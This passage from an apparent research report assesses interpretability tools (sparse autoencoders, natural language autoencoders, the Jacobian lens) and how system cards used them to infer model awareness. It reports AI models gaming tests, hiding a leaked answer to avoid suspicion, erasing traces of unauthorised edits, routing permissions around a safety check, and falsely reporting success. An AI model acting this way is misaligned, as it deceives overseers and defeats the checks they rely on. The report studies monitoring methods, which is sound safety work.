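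The study highlights one case where SAEs did help. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, it did so in 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. With three other tools, it did so in 14 or 15. The gap between chat and the SAE would arise by chance less than 2% of the time in a single planned comparison, but it comes from a study with hundreds of combinations of behaviour, training method and tool.

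The agent caused some of the failures. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, the readout included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that an agent has to pick out the relevant entries from a long feature list without knowing what to look for. A stronger agent might do better, but a person reading the list has the same problem.

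The benchmark is also limited to behaviours produced by narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces in activations than a behaviour that developed gradually. This could favour or hurt SAEs. Conversation with a model isn't always enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a separate game in which auditors without access to the model's internals failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

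### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of features with a few short paragraphs. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer $V$ receives an activation $x$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor $R$ reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the following error small:

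$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average of } \|x - R(z)\|^2, \qquad z \text{ written by } V \text{ from } x$$

The training has two stages. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation from the middle of a model as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many snippets of text, then trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the snippet's last activation and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation more accurately, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance, so their error vectors were still about 45–63% as long as the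 centred activation.

The formula allows the two parts to use $z$ as a private code, with a meaning other than the one it seems to have. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

#### Errors of a different kind

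An NLA has no dictionary, so feature splitting, absorption and wrong labels don't arise. Its descriptions can also contain whole propositions. When a prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 included the idea that even numbers were rewarded, whereas a list of features might show only "even numbers" and "reward".

A verbalizer can make things up. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but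 the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

Those results concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. We don't know whether the same rules of thumb work for claims about the model's thoughts. One reason for caution is that the summaries used in the first stage came from a prompt that asked Opus to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about". The researchers say that this prompt "leads the witness". If a description sounds like a train of thought, some of that style may come from training.

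Activation oracles, a related type of verbalizer, answer questions about an activation. This makes them convenient, but the wording of a question can suggest an answer. In the same study, simple rewordings changed the oracles' scores by up to 10%.

#### The same game again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried NLAs on the Haiku model from the auditing game. They trained an NLA and an SAE at the same layer, using only generic text, and gave both to agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A run succeeded if the agent established that the model knew its habits exploited documented flaws in reward models.

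Agents with the NLA could win without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any setting. Their features picked out single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The NLA helped agents find that idea but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. This advantage depended on the layer, as NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

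The comparison is not quite even, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the Haiku model and its weights already contained what that model had learned from the fake Oxford study. It may have decoded "known reward model biases" from the activation, or it may have decoded only an odd recipe and supplied the explanation from its weights. Either would help an auditor find the hidden aim, but only the first would support a claim that the model was thinking about those biases at that token. A useful control would be to give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku and check whether it still mentions the biases.

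### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It translates an activation into the words it would tend to make the model say, now or later in the text, and needs neither a dictionary nor a verbalizer.

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each number in the final layer's activation would change per unit of change in each number at an earlier layer. The researchers calculated these tables for 1,000 prompts and averaged them:

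$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial x_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,\,t}} \quad \text{over prompts, tokens } t \text{ and later tokens } t' \ge t$$

The average includes $t' = t$. To read an activation at layer $\ell$, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual last step, which turns a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The readout is the list of highest-scoring tokens.

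Gradient attribution also uses slopes, but it takes them from the passage under study, while the lens uses average slopes from other passages. The lens therefore shows what an activation tends to make the model output in general, not what it did in this passage. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens returned "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. On a model trained to exploit reward-model biases, the lens returned "reward" and "bias".

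Each of the lens's directions belongs to a token in the model's own vocabulary, so no language model has to write labels for them and they don't change with a random seed. But the lens can miss a concept that has no single-token name. In roughly the first third of the layers its output is mostly noise, and in the last few it mainly shows the next word. Its words can also be ambiguous. In safety tests, it sometimes gave "fake" and "fictional", which could describe the test or a document within it. When Gurnee and colleagues removed those directions, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had not otherwise shown, which is much better evidence than the words alone that it had recognised a test.

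This method shares several problems with SAEs. The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so the token directions overlap and interfere. Both methods also rely on linear directions and leave someone reading only the top of a very long list.

#### Improvements in 2026

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the lens works significantly better when it averages over only the 10–20% of positions with the largest slopes, instead of every position. A calculation shows why this could help. Suppose a direction raises the score of "missing" by 1 at 200 positions and by 0 at 800 others, and each measurement has independent noise with a standard deviation of 5. The average over all 1,000 positions is 0.2, with a standard error of 0.16. The average over the useful 200 is 1.0, with a standard error of 0.35, so the signal is more than twice as large relative to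 the noise.

The J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*) groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the noisy groups. It also traces effects back through the layers using a method from another variant, the R-lens, and filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, Ayonrinde and Lindsey found it more reliable than either earlier lens at showing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, but they call this result preliminary. The J++ lens is still a single linear map at each layer, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the restriction to tokens among the method's remaining limits.

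### When agreement adds evidence

Suppose an SAE lists "secrecy" for the message to the account owner, an NLA outputs a description saying that the model is concealing a loss, and the lens gives "hide". The three methods may all be wrong on the same occasions, so their agreement is not necessarily three independent pieces of evidence.

Say that a claim starts with a 1% chance of being true, and that each tool supports it in 90% of true cases and 10% of false ones. One positive reading raises the chance to 8%. The effect of a second depends on how often the second tool is wrong when the first one is:

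| Second tool also wrong, when the first is wrong | Chance that the claim is true after both agree |
|---|---|
| 10% of the time (independent) | 45% |
| 50% of the time | 14% |
| 90% of the time | 8% |

In the last row, the second tool adds nothing. In practice, it could easily add almost nothing if all three tools read the same activation at one layer. For example, all three could indicate concealment when the model is only checking a colleague's lie.

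Similar language models can also introduce the same mistake at several stages. One may label the SAE's features, another may write the NLA's description, and a third may judge whether the two agree. All three were trained on the same stories about scheming machines. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between NLA descriptions and SAE features, but note that the descriptions were often more specific. For example, a "deception" feature would support the word "deception" in a description, but not the claim that the model planned to deceive its user.

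In one case, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, along with a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and an attribution graph supported this, with a feature for "ends in 91" outcompeting one for "ends in 92". The descriptions also referred to deception, but only on the token where the model gave its answer, and the graph had little bearing on that part of the reading. The researchers sensibly concluded that the model had registered a discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

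Evidence from outside the activations is stronger. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the NLA's descriptions kept mentioning that language long before the answer began. The team suspected the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. They then found such examples in the training data, and an error in the verbalizer could not have put them there.

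### Changing the prompt

An easier check, which doesn't require access to the training data, is to change the prompt in a way that should change the supposed thought. In the Russian case, the user had mentioned vodka, which might have explained the Russian reply. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

For the account agent, suppose the claim is that "secrecy" reflects an effort to hide its own mistake. That claim makes different predictions for different edits:

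| Change to the prompt | "Secrecy" feature | Message to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| The owner and the bank have other names | stays active | still false |
| The money is recovered before the agent writes | goes silent | says the money is safe, truthfully |
| The bank caused the loss, not the agent | weakens | admits the loss more often |

The first edit is a control. If changing a name turns off the feature or makes the model honest, the other two results mean little. If the third edit makes the model honest but leaves the feature as strong as before, "secrecy" is probably not tracking the motive. If the feature weakens but the model keeps lying, the feature may represent who was at fault without affecting the message. Even if both change as predicted, the prompt could be affecting them separately, so an ablation is still needed to test whether the feature affects the model's honesty.

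Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this approach to check whether Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested when it doesn't say so. They marked a transcript as aware if the NLA's description of any of 50 random tokens referred to an evaluation. They marked more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. They then had Claude rewrite the prompts from 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were within the noise.

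These results support the method, but rewriting the questions changed their format as well as their realism. A verbalizer that responded to benchmark style would also mention evaluations less often after the rewrite, whether or not the model represented the questions as a test. The researchers tried to exclude descriptions that only mentioned a test-like format, but found this difficult. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts were marked, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. SAE features are open to the same confusion between reading about a concept and applying it to oneself.

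The measure also missed awareness that the model stated openly. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the model voiced its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it's being tested.

Experiments that change the prompt need to be repeated as much as steering experiments do. In the experiment that rewarded even numbers, Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number but usually gave an even one, and it did so more often when the reward was larger, as one would expect if the reward were the cause. But small details of the prompt also changed the answer, so a single before-and-after comparison could have been misleading. The effect also seems not to replicate on the public version of the model.

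### From decomposition to investigation

The companies that developed these tools have changed what they use them for. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has moved towards work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misbehaviour that models don't put into words and tracing the causes of particular incidents. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

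Lindsey gives two reasons relevant to readouts. First, models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their text may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Second, AI systems, including Claude, have carried out real cyberattacks and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and such incidents need to be investigated and explained publicly. Lindsey writes that those investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

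This change of priorities isn't evidence that SAE features are wrong, and a team can stop trying to decompose a whole model while still using features to generate ideas. But it does make accuracy more important in short readouts. A mislabelled feature in a research dictionary wastes some of a researcher's time, but in a public account of an incident it may determine whether people think the model made a mistake or lied.

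## A worked case: the features reported for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic used active features as evidence that Claude Mythos Preview knew it was being deceptive, and journalists soon repeated the claim. The claim appears in the model's *System Card* (2026), a long report on its abilities and safety tests. The 32 pages of Section 4.5 cover the model's internals and include single readouts, large-scale monitoring and steering experiments, so most of the checks in the earlier sections of this report apply to some part of it.

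The claim concerns a few incidents in which earlier versions of the model broke a rule and then seemed to hide it. In one, the model came across the answer to its task somewhere it had been told not to look, and disguised this. In another, it found a way to edit files without permission and kept the edits out of the change history. In a third, an automatic safety check blocked the model from using extra permissions, and the model tried to get them past the check in a less obvious form. Such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions in internal testing, and Anthropic found no clear cases in the final version.

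The transcripts already show what the model did, so the features matter only as evidence of its state of mind. In the summary of its findings, Anthropic reports that features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes. It takes this to indicate that the earlier versions "were aware their actions were deceptive", even where their written reasoning left this unclear. This is a claim about belief, the last and strongest of the four claims that people base on a readout.

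### How the press repeated it

Transformer's headline, *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, states the claim as fact, while the article is slightly more careful, writing that interpretability techniques "suggest the model knew exactly what it was doing". TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* calls both SAE features and the activation verbalizer's descriptions "signals", so a reader can't tell which tool found what. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* repeats the list of features as evidence about AI systems escaping control. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) says the whole evaluation "reads like a thriller".

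I don't think the journalists are mainly to blame. Transformer and TechRadar both explained that the worst examples came from early versions, and Transformer also quoted Anthropic's view that the model was trying to finish its tasks and had no hidden goal. Anthropic had already inferred awareness from active features in its summary. Whether the evidence supports that inference depends on the contents of section 4.5.

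### Single transcripts

The features come from one SAE, which Anthropic trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, using a single snapshot from late in the model's training. The transcripts, however, came from several early versions of the model. The displays give readers more than the labels, but section 4.5 doesn't report the dictionary's size, how much variance it explains, any scores for the labels, or whether the same features appear in a second dictionary.

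#### A workaround the model may have thought legitimate

In one coding session, a safety check stopped the model from writing a risky permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the check was right. It then planned to leave the setting out but include an option to add it, with a comment telling the user to do so when running the script. While it wrote this plan, features for evasion and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned neither.

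Someone who saw only those features would probably conclude that the model knew it was doing something underhand. But when the check first blocked the model, the activation verbalizer's descriptions suggested that it thought the task legitimately required the setting and that it was right to leave it to the user. Anthropic concludes that the secrecy features track the model getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. The model also wrote the plan down for the user, so it was hardly keeping it secret from them. When the check blocked this version too, the model gave up and wrote a clean script.

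This appears to be the third incident in the summary. If so, the summary's statement about awareness covers a case that Anthropic's detailed analysis treats much more cautiously. The two accounts can both be true, because a model could know it was disguising something and still think it was allowed to. But a reader of the summary would not guess that the verbalizer's output had suggested an innocent explanation.

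#### Risk without clear evidence of guilt

In another session, the model lacked the credentials to finish a task. The user insisted that it had done so before, and the model searched for credentials it hadn't been given. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active, and those for unsafe code were most active when the model proposed one of its riskiest steps. Anthropic writes that both the features and the verbalizer suggested that the model registered its actions as possibly unsafe or out of bounds, but neither gave clear evidence that it knew the actions were explicitly wrong.

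This supports the claim that the model represented security risk, and probably no more. A model reviewing someone else's attempt to find credentials would need to represent the same thing. Anthropic also saw features for persisting after failure, switching to a fallback method and finding something valuable. It speculates that the model's desire to meet the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk. That may be true, but a feature for persisting after failure should also be active in any long, harmless debugging session. Comparing the feature's activation in the two kinds of session would show whether it was unusually strong here.

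#### Two cover-ups

The session with the forbidden file edits is the most interesting test of what features can add, because the model's behaviour had two plausible explanations. Its workaround deleted itself after running, and the model wrote in a code comment that this would keep later comparisons between files clean, which Anthropic accepts is technically plausible. But features for strategic manipulation were active during the clean-up, and the verbalizer described it as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

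Code that erases its own traces looks like malware whatever the reason for writing it, so a concealment feature could be responding to the kind of code rather than to the model's motive. A good control would be to have a user openly ask for the same clean-up to keep the file history tidy. If the features were just as strong in that case, they would not be evidence about the motive. Anthropic reports no such comparison and no ablation of these features in this session. The verbalizer's similar output adds only a little evidence, because it comes from the same activations and could be wrong in the same way. The model's own use of the word "sneaky" for its plan is at least as good evidence as either tool's output.

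The evidence for deception is strongest in the session with the leaked answer, and most of it comes from the model's written reasoning. While debugging something else, the model ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer. It submitted that answer without disclosing the leak, and widened the margin of error so that it would look "tight but not implausibly tight". That wording plainly shows the model was trying to avoid suspicion. The features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation fit the text, which gives us some reason to trust their labels here, but they add little to the written reasoning.

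The interpretation of some other features in this session is more doubtful. When the model wrote that seeing the answer had been unintentional, features for rationalising theft and "just following orders" were active. Anthropic suggests that the model regarded its explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. But Anthropic also thinks the original search was accidental, which would make the explanation true. The model might still have been using a true statement as an excuse, but the activity of a feature for excuses can't show whether the model believed what it wrote.

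Part of the evidence that the search was accidental is that no concerning features were active when the model wrote it. This is weak evidence unless we know how often these features activate during deliberate searches. The cheating features did activate later in the same session, so the dictionary at least had features for this kind of content. Checking the features on a few dozen deliberate searches would have been a much better test.

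### The monitoring pipeline

Anthropic also used features to search through large numbers of transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores. The procedure was roughly as follows:

1. List the concepts of concern in advance, including reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating), unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness and distress.
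2. Generate pairs of texts that differ in one of these concepts, and use them to find the matching features. Add notable features from earlier investigations.
3. Record each feature's maximum strength on each sampled transcript, and flag the transcript if that maximum is in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
4. Have a Claude model sort the flagged transcripts into groups, and remove the groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
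5. Filter the remaining groups for notable or concerning behaviour, and have people review the worst.

This is much better than picking striking labels from one transcript, because most of the concepts were fixed in advance and the features had to respond to them in matched texts. Removing fiction and passive reading also deals with two of the most common reasons a "deception" feature is active when the model isn't deceiving anyone.

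The threshold is weak, though. Even 50 independent features would together flag about 39% of ordinary transcripts, so most of the filtering must happen in the sorting and reviewing. Anthropic doesn't report how many features it used, how many transcripts they flagged, or what share remained after each step. The share removed as fiction or reading would be especially useful, because it would show how often these features are active for uninteresting reasons. Anthropic also doesn't estimate how many bad transcripts the features missed.

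These gaps matter less if the features are used only to find transcripts worth reading. One flagged transcript contains the successful search for grading criteria described earlier. In another, the model decided that its browser tools weren't enough for a task and found an unintended way to run commands. Readers can judge both from what the model did. The "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass" features were useful for finding these transcripts, but that doesn't show that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

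The third published example shows how a feature's label can be reported as a finding. The model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training scenario left it without a tool to do so, so it emptied them instead. A feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this. Anthropic writes that the model internally represented ignoring the implied restriction as morally wrong. Transformer makes a stronger claim, that the model "did the action it perceived as shameful anyway".

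Emptying the files was a valid solution to the task, so it isn't obvious why anyone would be ashamed of it. The feature may respond more broadly to admitting a fault or settling for an imperfect substitute, in which case "guilt and shame" is too narrow a label. Even if the label is right, the active feature shows only that the concept is present, not that the model represents this action as shameful. One test would be to give the model explicit permission to empty the files and see whether the feature stops activating.

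### What steering showed

To study destructive actions, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which the model had done something hard to reverse without permission. It cut each session just before the action, had the model continue from there many times, and steered it with a large set of candidate directions, including SAE features, emotion vectors and persona vectors. Emotion vectors come from comparing the model's activations on stories about different emotions, and persona vectors come from comparing its activations when it plays different characters.

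The three groups of directions that had reliable effects were all emotion or persona vectors. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or characters such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions than in similar sessions where the model stopped to think, while negative emotion and careful persona vectors were less active.

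This is some of the best causal evidence in section 4.5, because an intervention and a comparison of unsteered sessions support the same conclusion. It supports the claim that the model uses these representations to produce its output. But it isn't evidence about the SAE features in the headlines, and someone looking for the cause in a list of alarming labels probably wouldn't have started with "peaceful".

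#### The dual role of an alarming feature

Anthropic steered one SAE feature, "unsafe and risky code", in the session where the model searched for credentials. Strongly amplifying the feature often made the model stop, call the task unsafe and refuse to continue, though it might be expected to make the model more reckless. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search for credentials, but without the refusals. The model didn't consider looking for credentials and tried to finish the task by ordinary means.

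In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents the risky action but also carries a negative connotation. Making a weak feature a little stronger mainly makes the idea of the action more available to the model. When the feature is very strong, its negative connotation triggers a refusal.

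Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose that the model has to think of the action and then not refuse:

| "Unsafe and risky code" feature | Thinks of the action | Refuses, having thought of it | Takes the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Unchanged | 70% | 10% | 63% |
| Moderately amplified | 90% | 20% | 72% |
| Strongly amplified | 98% | 90% | 10% |

The action is equally rare in the first and last rows, but for opposite reasons, so steering in only one direction would mislead.

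The obvious alternative explanation is that steering disrupts the model. Hunting for credentials is unusual, so almost any large disturbance might make it rarer, whichever way the researchers steer. Anthropic answers part of this objection by showing that the effect appeared well before the output became incoherent, and that steering in opposite directions led to clearly different behaviour. But it reports no comparison with random directions or unrelated features for this experiment, and the plotted results come from one transcript. Random steering can change refusal rates by itself, so I would want to see that comparison before relying on the dual role.

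The separate evidence for a negative connotation is fairly thin. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature all represent unpleasant, agitated emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". Those three each have a cosine of only 0.13 with the feature, which is well above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions but means each accounts for less than 2% of the feature direction's squared length. Vectors for similar emotions also tend to point in similar directions, so the ten matches are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be.

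The steering results support the claim that this direction can affect whether the model searches for credentials. They are weaker evidence about what the feature did in the original session, because Anthropic's method adds the direction at every token instead of removing the feature where it was active. If the dual-role account is right, a list of top features also can't show whether a strong "unsafe and risky code" feature is pushing the model towards a dangerous action or is about to stop one.

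#### Effects that change during training

A feature's effect may change from one version of a model to the next. Anthropic cut off transcripts just before various kinds of misbehaviour and had two versions of the model continue them, one from before post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) and one from after it. Cheating at tasks and overeager behaviour increased the most after post-training, while deception and destructive actions became slightly less common.

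When the researchers tried to trace these changes to particular features, they found that the features' causal effects had often changed during post-training. They also found no clear correlation between a feature's effect under steering and how much its activation had shifted. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases from the behaviour worked better, and turned up examples that had directly rewarded it.

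This complicates the method Wang and colleagues used to find the "toxic persona" feature, which was to start with features whose activation rose during training. If a feature's effect can also change, its activation could rise without making the behaviour more common, or stay level while the behaviour increases. Similarly, a steering result from one early version of Mythos Preview may not explain a readout from another.

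### Hidden awareness of graders and tests

The model's internals sometimes suggested that it was thinking about how someone would grade its work, although it never wrote this down. In one training episode, it used a method that the instructions had ruled out, then falsely claimed in a marker in its code that it hadn't. In another, it had been told not to modify the test files, but it deleted one that its changes had broken and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens in the second episode.

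Anthropic says it did not test whether this hidden awareness affected what the model did. The finding therefore supports the claim that the model represented a grader, but not that this representation caused it to delete the file. The instructions mentioned a reward for passing tests, so it would be surprising if the model had no representation of grading.

In the episode with the deleted file, an SAE feature for self-aware rule-breaking was active, but none for awareness of a grader was. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the dictionary is too small to have learned the missing feature. That is reasonable, but somewhat inconsistent with the treatment of the leaked-answer session, where the absence of concerning features counted as evidence that the search was accidental. Unless the dictionary's sensitivity to the features in question has been measured, it is too easy to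 attribute a feature's absence to the dictionary only when that absence contradicts the preferred interpretation.

#### Where the 7.6% comes from

The most widely quoted numbers, on whether the model realised it was being tested, don't come from SAE features either. In Anthropic's automated audits, another AI model plays the user and invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic removed scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring, then had the verbalizer describe the activation just before each of the model's replies. A language model judged whether each description referred to an evaluation. Another check looked for awareness of being tested in the reply itself.

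| What is being counted | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| Turns in the audits | 7.6%, mostly unspoken (another 9.4% were ambiguous) |
| Separate conversations in the audits | about 29%, counting unspoken awareness |
| Turns in ordinary coding sessions | about 0.3% |

The first two rows are compatible because a conversation counts if any one of its turns does. At 7.6% per turn, four independent turns would give 27%. So the 29% in Anthropic's summary doesn't mean the model suspected a test 29% of the time. Since Anthropic had not applied the method to earlier models, the number also isn't evidence that Mythos Preview was more suspicious than they were.

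The last row serves as a control. Only seven of about 2,700 turns in 465 real coding sessions showed signs of test awareness, so the verbalizer doesn't produce such signs everywhere. The rate per turn was about 25 times as high in the audits. TechRadar's list of key points reported the audit figure as "7.6% of interactions", which sounds like ordinary use, where the rate was far lower. However, the coding sessions were also much less dramatic than the audits, and Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes conversations, even real ones.

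A second tool, a probe, gave only limited support. The researchers built it from the average difference between prompts that announced a test and otherwise similar prompts that didn't. The probe was noisy, and its results correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. Both methods strongly flagged the four examples that Anthropic describes in detail, so those examples make the agreement look stronger than it was.

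Anthropic then tested causation by suppressing three directions related to evaluation awareness. This modestly increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. Control directions, made from pairs such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had smaller or insignificant effects. These results support the claim that something in the model related to testing affects its behaviour. The experiment has the controls that the "unsafe and risky code" experiment lacks, but its directions came from contrasting prompts, not from the SAE.

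### Later system cards

Anthropic kept the SAE pipeline for its next models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, uses much the same concepts and 99th-percentile threshold. In some flagged transcripts the model kept switching between answers, and in others it built its solution around a narrow test case.

Anthropic also tried the reverse, starting from transcripts already flagged for bad behaviour. A Claude-based investigator could search all the features active on a transcript and was instructed to look for conflicts between the model's internals and its stated reasoning. Because it had so many features to search and was told to look for conflicts, it would probably find some apparent ones even in honest transcripts. Running it on matched honest transcripts would therefore be a valuable control.

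One of its findings is more convincing than most. The model described an image that wasn't there, and a "missing attachment" feature was active during its reasoning, although the text never mentioned the problem. This is better evidence of dishonesty than a "deception" feature would be, because it concerns the specific fact that made the answer false. It still doesn't prove that the model knew the image was missing. An easy next step would be to stop the model at that point and ask whether it could see an image.

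The Opus 4.8 experiments also show why control directions matter. Suppressing evaluation awareness again increased misbehaviour, but this time steering with the control directions did too, though less strongly. One control reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested about as much as the real directions did. Anthropic reports that steering at this strength also made the output measurably worse, so the results are harder to interpret.

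By June, Anthropic relied much less on SAE features. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it now flagged transcripts with probes trained on the concepts of concern, and ran these probes on every transcript for most of post-training. It used a natural language autoencoder for most of the interpretation. Probe labels, like feature labels, can mislead. For example, a probe for "feeling bored" unexpectedly flagged a case of cheating at a coding task.

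The June card is more careful about method. Anthropic warns that the autoencoder's descriptions are not reliable readouts of the model's thoughts. On their own, they show that the model associates its situation with certain concepts, not that it is reasoning about or acting on them. Yet the card's executive summary says that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" when it does something reckless or destructive. As in April, the claim about awareness appears at the front, more than a hundred pages before the reasons for doubting it.

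Later system cards contain less analysis of model internals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, each contain about five pages of it, in a part of the alignment assessment about how far to trust the assessment's results.
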